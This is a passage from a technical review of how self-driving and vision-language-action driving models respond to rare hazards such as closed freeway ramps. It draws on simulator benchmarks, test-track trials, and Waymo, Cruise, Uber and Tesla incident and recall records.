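| Alpamayo-1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 16% | 46% |
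| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 14% | 38% |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models plan better in rare scenes. Three older models that write no reasoning scored between 2.74 and 3.52. Three of the four reasoning models in the table scored higher than all of them, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored lower than two of them. The reasoning at test time does not seem to be the source of the advantage, because removing it changed the scores by less than 0.2 points. When the researchers raised the randomness of the two Alpamayo models' text until it became nonsense, the models still kept most of their planning ability. Larger pretrained networks, more driving data or the effect of explanations during training could each account for the advantage.

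Priyadershi and Frtunikj got a different result. When they suppressed Alpamayo-R1's text, the model's average path error on clean images rose from 2.01 to 2.31 metres. Both findings may hold, since they concern different models. In the KAIST study, too, deleting the text changed R1's paths but not Alpamayo-1.5's. The methods also differ. Priyadershi and Frtunikj cut the model off after one token, an unusual state that might itself harm planning, while Wagner and colleagues let the Alpamayo models write their text, then hid it from the path generator.

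Wagner and colleagues converted the stated actions into a path with a simple equation of vehicle motion, to test whether the actions or the model's own trajectory was right when the two disagreed. For eight of the ten models, the stated actions did better in about 60% to 86% of disagreements, and following them raised the average planning score. They describe these models as good planners with bad decoders.

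Part of that gain may come from the conversion, which the researchers tuned on other scenes from the same dataset. Six of the ten models have no built-in path generator and must write out coordinates as text, which they do badly. The models with the weakest paths gained most. The two Alpamayo models had the best paths, and their stated actions were usually worse than what the car did.

### Explanations and actions that fail separately

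Most of these models, then, produce a better response in their text than in their path, while the Alpamayo models usually do the opposite. Foutter and colleagues tested both outputs on 66 real scenes, using an image model to add hazards such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a falling cyclist. They designed each scene so that a correct response would require a substantial change in both the reasoning and the path.

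Alpamayo-1.5's text responded appropriately in 16.9% of scenes (about 11) and its path in 15.4% (about 10). The model recognised the hazard and responded because of it in only about three scenes. Text and path would both have responded in about two scenes if they were independent, so there is little sign that mentioning a hazard in the text helped the car avoid it. Neither output responded in at least 45 scenes. When a cyclist fell into the road, the model wrote that it would yield but then steered without slowing down.

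A model that Foutter and colleagues had trained for consistency between scene, reasoning and path did better on paths. Its path responded to the hazard in about 21 scenes and its text in 12, and it met the joint standard in five. The difference between five and three is too small to show that the training helped. The hazards were artificial and Google's Gemini judged the responses, so the researchers treat the figures as a sign of direction rather than a measure of driving skill.

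These results include all four outcomes in the ramp table, and they complicate the use of traces as a warning system. Yu and colleagues found that 27% of the mismatched paths in their reliable set were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones, so a mismatch between text and path is a useful warning sign. In a separate set from hazardous scenes, checking for mismatches would have caught 10 of 15 unsafe paths. It would have missed the other five because the cars did what their text said. It would also miss a policy that writes "taking the exit to follow the route" and then drives through the cones.

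## Simulator and test-track studies of unfamiliar hazards

Only a closed-loop test can show whether a car heading for the cones would brake at the last moment, hit them, or stop and never move again. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) puts unfamiliar obstacles and road users into the CARLA simulator. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) narrows the gap between two parked cars until nothing can pass. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) inserts hidden pedestrians into reconstructed street scenes and then tests a full-size car on a track. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) audits a simulated car that queries a vision-language-action model for help when it gets stuck.

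Together they cover five default actions that can be unsafe.

| Default action | At the closed ramp | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying on | The car takes the exit at its usual speed. | Gerstenecker and colleagues; Bulat and colleagues |
| Following the vehicle ahead | The car follows another into the roadworks, or keeps its distance from one that isn't there. | Gerstenecker and colleagues, for one model and without a separate count |
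| Late braking | The car responds to the cones when it is too close to stop. | Luo and colleagues |
| Needless stopping | The car brakes for cones that leave the exit open. | Bulat and colleagues; Luo and colleagues |
| Freezing | The car stops and stays put when it could safely move on. | Luo and colleagues; Pal |

The last two are on the list because a car that stops in a live lane can cause a crash, and because stopping would improve its score on a test that counts only collisions.

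### Familiar and altered routes

Fail2Drive consists of 100 pairs of short routes in one large simulated town. The two routes in a pair have the same road, starting positions and traffic. Some pairs replace a familiar hazard with an unfamiliar one, such as a pedestrian with a crocodile. Others add a hazard to an uneventful route, for example by blocking the whole road. The replacements test familiarity better, because the car has to respond in both versions. The added hazards make true counterfactual pairs, but a policy that fails on them may not have recognised the hazard or may never have learned to stop and wait.

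Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on the new scenarios, although similar objects may appear in web pretraining data. The benchmark therefore compares causes that have many driving examples with causes that have none, and does not test causes with only a few.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, each with three random seeds. They included the VLAs SimLingo and ORION; TransFuser++, which combines a camera with lidar; and PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives exact object positions from the simulator. On average, the models completed 63% of the familiar routes without an infraction and 48% of the altered ones. The paper's headline figure of 22.8% is this 15-point drop expressed as a relative change. *BLUE* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, gives the formula as the difference between the two scores divided by the familiar-route score.

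PlanT 2.0 fell furthest, from 85% to 58%, and SimLingo fell from 79% to 55%. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data scored 97% and 95%. This shows that the altered routes are passable, but not that the driver generalises, since the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios.

The drop depended on the response the scene required. For the four strongest models, a score combining driving quality and success fell by 54% where the car needed a behaviour rare in training, such as waiting at a blocked road. It fell by 34% where the car had to steer round an unfamiliar object, and by only 7% where it had to slow down or stop for one. The models were much better at applying a practised response to a new object than at producing a new response. Strict scoring accounts for part of the 7%. With snow or stickers on the stop signs, SimLingo's violations rose from 6%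 to 33% of scenarios, but it still recognised the signs and merely stopped too far from the line.

### Obstacles in plain view

In one group of routes, lorries, vans or hay bales block the full width of the road, and the car should wait until the simulator removes them after a minute. In one example, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive on at full speed. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop on these routes, 69.5%, and better detection would not have helped it because it already receives every object's position.

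Detection failed in other scenes. When unfamiliar objects were in the lane, all four models scored between 11 and 23 out of 100. In one of these scenes, TransFuser++ detected nothing, although the object was clearly visible in its lidar data.

Edits to the roadworks scenes showed what some models were responding to. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at a standard construction site and 0 when the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the warning sign. PlanT 2.0 also swerved round a mailbox that was not in its way but stood on the centre line, in a position where CARLA's roadworks usually have cones. A learned shortcut of changing lanes when cones appear in a certain place would explain both why PlanT 2.0 did not respond to the site without cones and why it swerved needlessly round the mailbox.

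These scores come from very few scenes. The 100 pairs cover 17 kinds of scenario, or about six pairs per kind, so a fall from 100 to 0 after a particular edit may be based on a single route.

SimLingo is the clearest case of a model giving generic explanations while driving. On routes where a small group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, it collided in 87% of cases. Its text often mentioned following a car or cyclist when neither was there. The model did plan a lower speed, so its action was not entirely generic. But following distances that suit a moving car are too short for people who may stop at any moment, and the models tended to hit the pedestrians when they paused.

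Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that models in unfamiliar situations default to memorised patterns, typically lane-following, rather than stopping or waiting. Their results support this for behaviours absent from training, but much less for simple braking.

### When pushing through scores better than stopping

The usual CARLA driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for infractions. A car that stops at a closed road completes less of its route, so a car that pushes through can score higher. Bulat and colleagues measured this with two parked cars that leave a gap of between 0 and 3.64 metres. They classed the four narrowest gaps as blocked and ran each with three traffic seeds.

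| Policy | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Average driving score in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 | 52.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 44.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 39.2 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 39.1 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 36.1 |

SimLingo hit the parked cars every time and scored highest. BridgeDrive, which pushed a parked car as far as 55 metres, scored lowest, so the driving score doesn't consistently favour either behaviour.

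A policy that always stops would look perfect in this table, so the researchers also counted how often each policy passed through gaps that were wide enough. TFv6, a relative of TransFuser++, did not pass through 8 of 24. In another test, with a vending machine and waste bins near the lane, it did not pass in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing stuck out into the lane. Its stopping at the blocked gap may therefore be partly a response to clutter.

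The summary measure averages the share of correct passes and the share of correct stops, so a car that never moves scores 0.5. TFv6 scored 0.60, the best of the learned policies, while SimLingo scored 0.28 and BridgeDrive 0.26. The measure also includes left turns across oncoming traffic, where stopping for parked cars did not reliably predict waiting for moving ones. TransFuser++ stopped at every closed gap but waited in none of the 29 cases where the gap in traffic was too short, while TFv6 waited in six of them.

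TFv6 and BridgeDrive learned some faults from the rule-based expert whose demonstrations they were trained on. When the vending machine stood partly in the lane, the expert hit it in all 36 runs, and so did both learned policies.

### Training with hidden pedestrians

Luo and colleagues looked for failures to train on. They rebuilt 140 nuScenes scenes in 3D and added a parked vehicle with a pedestrian who steps out from behind it 1.1 to 2 seconds before the self-driving car would arrive. A paired control scene has the parked vehicle but no pedestrian. A rule-based expert demonstrated the correct driving in both versions. After each round of training, the researchers checked which timings still led to collisions and generated more scenes with those timings.

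They trained two VLAs, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, and one planner without language, LAW. The table shows their open-loop scores (from 0 to 1) on scenes kept out of training, before and after five rounds.

| Model | Plans without a collision | Slowing before the parked vehicle | Extra braking once the pedestrian appears | Needless braking in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 → 0.58 | 0.10 → 0.58 | 0.09 → 0.12 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
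| ReCogDrive | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.30 → 0.63 | 0.05 → 0.19 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| LAW | 0.97 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 0.87 | 0.04 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 0.01 |

Both VLAs improved mainly by slowing down before the parked vehicle, as the expert does whether or not a pedestrian is behind it. They improved much less at responding to the pedestrian, the critical cause of the emergency stop. Slowing near a parked vehicle is good driving, but it would not help with a pedestrian who steps out from somewhere the model hasn't learned to expect one.

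LAW looked safest before training because it hardly moved, as its results in the paired control scenes showed. The controls were just as important in training. When the researchers left them out of ReCogDrive's training data, the model learned to brake everywhere. Its collision-free score rose from 0.75 to 0.94, but its progress in the control scenes fell from 0.67 to 0.22.

Open-loop scores also did not reliably predict closed-loop driving. AutoVLA's open-loop collision-free score more than doubled after open-loop training, but in closed-loop simulation it hit the pedestrian in 75% of drives, up from 36% before any training. Two further rounds of training, in closed loop, cut this to 12%. AutoVLA passed the pedestrian safely in 60% of drives before training, 23% after open-loop training and 79% after closed-loop training. This rate rose at both stages for ReCogDrive, from 15% to 43% to 86%,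 and for LAW, from 0% to 23% to 42%.

### From the simulator to a test track

The researchers then had three versions of ReCogDrive control the speed of a full-size car, with a dummy as the pedestrian and no extra training on real footage. A trial counted as safe if the safety driver did not have to brake. The original model passed one of its five trials, and the version with open-loop training passed four of five. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 21% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.21). The 163 simulated pairs are much stronger evidence that the training changed the model's behaviour.

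The simulation results are weaker evidence about which version to put on a road. The version with closed-loop training did best in simulation, at 86%, but passed only two of its five track trials. With so few trials the order could be chance, but its speed also counts against it. When the dummy appeared, it was travelling at 4.4 m/s and the open-loop version at 2.9 m/s. Luo and colleagues suspect that closed-loop training put too much emphasis on the first point of each planned path. None of the versions brought the car to a complete stop.

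Rendering could also cause a gap between simulator and track results. *Gen-NCAP*, which proposes a generative simulator for such tests, attributes a large gap to unrealistic images and considers the problem especially serious for rare cases. Scenes rebuilt from real recordings look more natural than CARLA's, but the inserted pedestrian is still computer-generated, and a policy could learn to respond to its appearance.

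Traffic in these tests is also scripted. In Luo and colleagues' test, the pedestrian starts walking at a set time, whatever the car does. In Fail2Drive, the blockage disappears after a minute, so the car should wait. Waiting at a ramp that is closed for the night would leave the car stuck until morning.

Simulator results can vary between runs of the same scene. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same seed and got a driving score of either 53.7 or 32.2 each time. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics calculations diverged.

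Simulation is still the only practical way to rerun a scene with the cones removed and everything else unchanged. Such tests can show that a policy depends on a particular cue, as PlanT 2.0 does on the cones, but not how often that dependence would cause trouble on real roads.

### Hazards left out of training

Training on hidden pedestrians did little to improve how often the models stopped at stop signs. Before stop-sign training, the pedestrian-trained version of AutoVLA stopped before the line in 22% of cases, compared with 10% for the original model. For ReCogDrive, the figures were 0.3% and 0%. When Luo and colleagues then trained both models on stop signs, the pedestrian-trained versions learned more slowly than the originals. After four rounds, the pedestrian-trained version of AutoVLA had reached 60% and the original 90%.

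Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, trained SimLingo with a version of DAgger in which the expert's corrections also cover the moments before a mistake. Success on Fail2Drive's altered routes rose from 55% to 63%. The training routes contained no fully blocked roads, but the new version slowed and stopped at them, while the original SimLingo often kept its speed and hit the obstacle. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the policy learned a general habit of stopping when something blocks its path. That is plausible, but they also replaced the underlying language model, which might account for some of the gain.

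Engineers can improve success rates more by programming the missing behaviour. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the driving model unchanged and adds programmed skills for tasks such as passing an obstacle or crossing traffic. On the altered routes, success rose from 55% to 89% with SimLingo and from 75% to 94% with BridgeDrive. However, the developers had used 68 of the benchmark's 200 routes to refine the system, and they also gave SimLingo a lidar-based perception module. On the other 132 routes, a third model, AutoMoT, improved from 69% to 95%. This is good evidence that engineers can cover kinds of hazard they know about, but weaker evidence about kinds nobody has thought of, because those 132 routes come from the same benchmark.

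A hazard labelled "long-tail" may still be familiar to the model. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *SteerVLA* a gain of 8.04 points in driving score on a long-tail test, but they selected its 11 scenarios from an existing benchmark. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that models are usually trained and tested on the same CARLA scenarios.

### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

An engineered fallback could protect the car from hazards absent from the training data, provided that something triggers it. Ensemble disagreement is one of the older triggers. Engineers train several policies and treat a scene as unfamiliar when the policies' plans differ. ThriftyDAgger, a 2021 method that Zhong and colleagues review, combined this measure with a learned estimate of risk to decide when an expert should take over. Zhong and colleagues warn that such estimates may become unreliable in dangerous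 scenes unlike any in the training data. At the closed ramp, five policies trained on open ramps could all plan to take the exit, and the system would then treat the scene as familiar.

The paper's own trigger predicts collisions instead. It calculates whether braking would still prevent a crash and, if not, whether another manoeuvre would. In drives that ended in a collision, 82% of its first activations fell within the last two seconds before impact, and it detected 65% of the collisions in that window. The corresponding figures for the best alternative were 51% and 50%. But the trigger reads the exact positions of other road users from the simulator, so it is suited to collecting training data, not to monitoring a real car.

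Newer systems check the plan or the scene while the car drives. *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks each planned path against a refined description of the scene and proposes a recovery if no path passes. A recovery counts as successful if the new action finishes and normal driving then stays healthy for five simulated seconds. The success rate includes only attempted recoveries, so it would not reveal a hazard that the check missed.

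ROSE-Drive uses a small vision-language model to choose among five kinds of task, including passing an obstacle and yielding to an emergency vehicle. On 62 routes of familiar types, replacing this model with simple decision trees cut the number of successes from 60 to 50. The model chooses only from candidates produced by geometric rules, so it can't respond to a hazard that produces no candidate. On the same routes, the driving model succeeded on 39 by itself and on 41 with added perception and a filter that checks its commands, so detection alone was not enough. The rest of the improvement, up to 60, came with the skills, which gave the car other actions to take.

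Pal's Patronus measures novelty as the share of nearby vehicles and pedestrians whose behaviour has changed category since the previous control tick, a twentieth of a second earlier. This measure would miss many unfamiliar objects, such as a mattress lying on a motorway. Pal lists this as a fault and plans to have the language model judge whether an object belongs where it is. None of these systems comes with detection and false-alarm rates for unfamiliar hazards, which an engineer would need before relying on one.

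### Waiting for help, and the "green road obstacle"

In Patronus, a conventional planner lists a few manoeuvres that it has checked for collisions, and Alpamayo-1.5 picks one. If the software cannot interpret the model's output, the car takes the first workable option, which is normally to keep its lane. When the car has been stuck for about ten seconds, the software can prompt Alpamayo-1.5 for a series of small moves to free it.

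Pal recorded 36 episodes, or 33 minutes of simulated driving, in ordinary traffic and clear weather. The car kept its lane on 91% of control ticks. It sent eight requests for help and spent 22.9% of all ticks, about seven and a half minutes, waiting for an answer. Three requests led to an escape plan that the car carried out, and the other five stalled.

Pal traces the stalls, which look like freezing in a difficult scene, to the software between the two parts. This software cut off long prompts, which removed the list of commands the model was supposed to use. It could also accept an old answer as the reply to a new question, and it had no time limit. The lane keeping was also a designed default. Patronus is therefore an example of a badly connected engineered fallback and offers little evidence about what a learned policy does by default.

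Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning traces are more informative. In one, the model proposed moving right to get past a "green road obstacle" in the middle of the lane. Pal considers this proposal sound. However, the car may never have acted on it, because the software looked for exact keywords and did not recognise phrases such as "nudge to the right".

An explanation that calls a wheelie bin a "green road obstacle" is specific despite the vague name, because it includes where the object is and why it matters, and would be false if the object were gone. If the right response is to go round the object, the vague name is as good as "wheelie bin", and counting it as a failure would penalise the model for its word choice.

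A vague description becomes a problem when the right response depends on what the object is. A car doesn't need to swerve for an empty bag, and it needs to give a child crouching in a green coat far more room than a bin. At the ramp, "orange obstacles ahead, move left to pass them" describes the cones accurately, but following it takes the car into the roadworks. A tester could check for this failure by substituting an object that fits the same vague name but requires a different manoeuvre, then seeing whether the path changes. Pal's episodes don't include this test, so they cannot show whether the model recognised the object or only detected that something was in the way.

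## What deployed vehicles have done

In 2026, Waymo reported 24 occasions when its robotaxis drove into closed ramps or lanes on American freeways. The public records of these cases are much less detailed than a simulator study. Waymo's cars also don't run on a single learned policy. The company's recall filings describe separate functions for predicting what other road users will do and for avoiding them. A failure may therefore come from a learned model, a rule written by engineers, or the interaction between the two.

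### Closed freeways in 2026

When Waymo recalls its robotaxis, it reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and usually fixes it with a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July, covers 3,871 cars and the first 13 entries in the table. The other 11 entries led to a November recall of 4,488 cars, which Rivers and Wilkins (2026) describe in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

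| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. | It restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. | It restricted freeway driving again, recalled the cars and updated them all by 29 June. |
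| 1 October to 6 November | Cars entered closed lanes eight times. | It issued an update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. | It stopped freeway driving in every market and filed the second recall. |

Waymo's June report gives two possible reasons for the defect. Either the car failed to recognise the construction zone, or it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The two faults need different repairs. The first requires better recognition of closures, but with the second, the car may recognise the closure and still enter it because the software treats something else as more urgent.

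Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs. It joins the two reasons for the Bay Area cars with "and/or", so the report doesn't show how many of the seven had each fault. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, who said it "started freaking out" near where lanes were merging. That would fit a car giving too much weight to nearby traffic, but one passenger's impression is not enough to confirm this.

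California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV cited the fact that Waymo's cars repeatedly entered active construction zones despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events. The ban will stay in place until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. It applies only in California, but Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. Rivers wrote on 30 November that Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim measure.

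The Phoenix entries look like generic actions, because a car would also drive past the sign and into the ramp if the ramp were open. The Bay Area entries could be generic too, since cars on an open freeway normally move into the next lane to avoid a hazard. Whether either was a learned fallback depends on which part of the software chose the path, which Waymo has not disclosed.

The June remedy also strengthened the engineered fallbacks. The updated car slows when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and remote workers can give it more help once it has entered one. The slowing still depends on the car detecting a possible zone.

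### When a fix does not last

Waymo made changes after each group of entries, but more entries followed. One explanation is that each change worked only for the kinds of closure Waymo had already encountered. A sign beside a ramp and a line of cones along an open lane both mean that the road beyond is closed, but a system can learn to respond to one and not the other. Theory predicts this failure to generalise when a cause takes many forms and there are few training examples of each.

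The descriptions of the defect give this some support. The June remedy was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, yet the later defect, as Wilkins quotes it, was "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Recognition was therefore still a problem after the whole fleet had received the remedy.

As part of the June remedy, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better. This does not require the car to recognise anything, and it presumably helps Waymo route cars away from the zones. A good list of planned closures can protect a car that would drive through the cones, but it can also hide that weakness until a road crew starts early or closes a different lane.

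The dates allow for other explanations. The earliest date Rivers gives for the autumn entries is 1 October, more than three months after freeway service resumed on 25 June. If no car entered a closure over the summer, the remedy may have worked at first and a later software release may have undone it. A software release had already caused Waymo's school-bus fault in 2025. The November recall also includes cars with Waymo's sixth-generation system, while the June recall covered only the fifth generation.

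More freeway driving could also produce more entries, even if the cars had improved. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the fleet drove twice as many freeway miles in the second period, the number of entries per freeway mile fell by about 60%. The published accounts don't give freeway mileage for either period, and the spring restrictions make the comparison even less precise.

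More driving is a less convincing explanation for the three entries on 9 November, because they came only three days after an update meant to keep cars away from closed lanes. This reasoning depends on the date, which sources report differently. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) places three entries on US Route 101 on 5 November, before the update. Rivers, citing the recall documents, gives 9 November. Wilkins gives no exact date but places the three entries a few days after the update. KQED's report of 17 November also fits 9 November better, because it puts the Route 101 entries in the previous week.

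The repeated failures are good evidence that the fixes were incomplete. They are much weaker evidence that the cars failed because closures were rare in their training data, since a badly set priority or a faulty software release could produce the same sequence of events.

### Police signals and lost information

The DMV's order also cited a Waymo that tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it, often so that a crew can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, according to Rivers.

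Police cars are familiar objects, but this one had an unfamiliar role. On video, the self-driving car appears to overtake it as it would any slow vehicle, which would be a generic response. It might instead have been following a rule about getting out of the way of emergency vehicles. The video is consistent with either explanation.

Waymo filed its second November recall after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The defect is that a car may stop for a hand signal and then fail to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

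This car responded to the rare cause at first. When a van passes in front of an officer, the officer's order still applies, but the camera images resemble those from an ordinary junction. A policy that relies too much on its latest images would return to its generic action and drive on. Better recognition of hand signals would not fix this, because the car also has to remember the order. A learned model or an engineered rule about how long an instruction lasts may have made the car restart, but the published accounts do not identify which.

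In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crossings. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to predict that she would enter the car's path.

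The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed its response for one second. Engineers had added this delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms. The default behaviour was therefore designed rather than learned, as was the final fallback, a human operator who had been looking at a phone. The crash shows the danger of leaving a cause out of a design, but it provides little evidence about what a network learns when a cause is merely rare in its training data.

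### When another priority wins

Waymo's school-bus recall is the best documented of these cases because the company traced the fault to a particular software change. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 cars, Waymo reported that some cars stopped or began to stop and then drove on too early.

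Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The feature then began causing some cars waiting for a school bus to treat themselves as obstructing the bus and drive on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations from the autumn of 2025 and of no collisions.

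The keep-clear feature was engineered rather than learned. The prediction method may well have been a learned model, but the filing does not describe it. The failure occurred because one component's output triggered a rule in another, and more training clips of school buses would not necessarily have prevented it.

Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a fix that stopped its cars from prioritising keeping clear over waiting for the bus. A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, because Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations under review happened after the fix. The fix may have removed one cause of the violations and left others. Exposure could also have grown, as with the closed freeways, although that would not excuse the violations.

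In May 2026, Waymo filed another recall because its cars could slow for a flooded lane without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) limits the defect to faster roads and to water the car has detected as possibly too deep to cross. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes the event that led to the recall, in which an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected such water and continued at reduced speed.

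Slowing without stopping resembles the in-between speed that training on squared error produces. But an engineer could also have written a rule that lowers the speed near standing water, and the filing doesn't include enough information to tell which explanation is correct.

The interim remedy tightened the weather limits on driving and updated the maps, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. Like the freeway pause, this kept the cars away from the hazard without changing how they responded to it. That is a sensible way to protect people in the meantime, but it also prevents anyone from seeing on the road whether the response has improved.

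### Engineered fallbacks in unusual situations

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

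This was an engineered fallback, and it would probably have worked for one broken light. If remote workers can answer 100 requests a minute and 300 arrive each minute, 2,000 requests are waiting after ten minutes, even if every car has identified the dark light correctly. Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The cars could evidently handle dark lights in most cases, and the main weakness was a procedure designed for isolated requests.

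In October 2023, an engineered fallback directly injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi braked but also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and began to pull the car over, dragging her about six metres. These findings, published in January 2024, come from an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with the engineering consultancy Exponent.

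Pulling over after a minor side collision clears the lane and is often the right response, but with a person under the car, the only safe response was to stay still. Pulling over was generic in the everyday sense that it suited an ordinary collision and did not account for the person underneath. However, engineers had designed this response, and the car had not learned it by default. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how they respond after a collision.

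### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is closer to a single learned policy than Waymo's system is. Since 2024, a neural network trained end to end has done much of what hand-written code used to do. The fallback by design is the driver, who must watch the road and take over when necessary.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It opened another in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars, after 58 reports that Teslas using the system had broken traffic laws, including by driving through red lights and entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Both investigations began as preliminary evaluations, the first stage of a process that can lead to a recall.

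If the decision to drive through the red light came from the network, it was learned. But red lights are among the most common causes in any driving dataset, so rarity doesn't obviously explain the failure. NHTSA noted that several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and that Tesla had since taken action there. Repeated failures at one place suggest that something about the scene caused the error, perhaps an unusual arrangement of signals, which would make the light a familiar object in an unfamiliar combination. An error in the map or route data for that junction could also explain the failures.

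Waymo's cases involving closures and hand signals are clearer examples of rare causes than Tesla's cases. But Tesla's cases are more relevant to learned policies, because Tesla's software is more like the policies that researchers have tested.

### Fewer crashes, repeated failures

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. The recalls do not contradict this, because most of the failures behind them would not appear in a count of injury crashes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn freeway entries, and no collisions from the school-bus fault. An earlier recall followed 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles, none of which injured anyone (FOX 26 Houston, *Waymo recalls over 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*,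 2025).

A car can misread a scene and still avoid hitting people. In the school-bus report, Waymo pointed out that its cars' pedestrian detection and avoidance systems kept working while the cars passed the bus. A robotaxi in a closed lane may likewise steer round a worker without recognising that the lane is closed. This lowers the risk, but workers in a closed lane rely on traffic staying out of it.

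The overall crash rate can also fall while crashes from rare causes increase. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 99 in ordinary traffic and one from a rare cause. If a robotaxi fleet has 13 ordinary crashes and five from rare causes over the same distance, its total is 82% lower, but it has five times as many crashes from rare causes. These figures are invented, and Waymo's cars may be safer than human drivers in both categories, but an 82% overall reduction would not be enough to show that.

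The difference between ordinary and rare events may be especially large in freeway driving. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, called freeway driving without a human backup "very easy to learn, but very hard to master", according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. Hours of steady traffic give a car little practice with closures. Waymo's analysis ended in June, so it covers the spring entries but not the autumn ones.

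For closed lanes, the useful measure would be the number of entries per closure encountered. Twenty-four entries would be a failure rate of 0.24% if Waymo's cars met 10,000 closures in 2026, but 12% if they met 200. A fair comparison would also need the rate for human drivers, who sometimes drive into closed lanes too. The recall reports include none of these numbers. The San Francisco power cut is an exception among these cases because Waymo published how many dark junctions its cars crossed, though not how many times they stopped for too long.

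The 24 entries are also not independent. Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day, and five drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix on another. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas human drivers would react in different ways. A single unusual layout of cones could therefore produce several entries in a night, so the count is a poor guide to how many kinds of closure the software misreads.

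### What incident reports leave out

NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of a defect, and Waymo left it blank in both the June freeway report and the school-bus report. Waymo gave a fairly full explanation elsewhere in the school-bus report, but in the freeway report it gave only the two possible reasons. Readers without the car's internal records cannot tell whether a perception model missed the cones, a planner gave them too little weight, or the car had outdated information about the closure.

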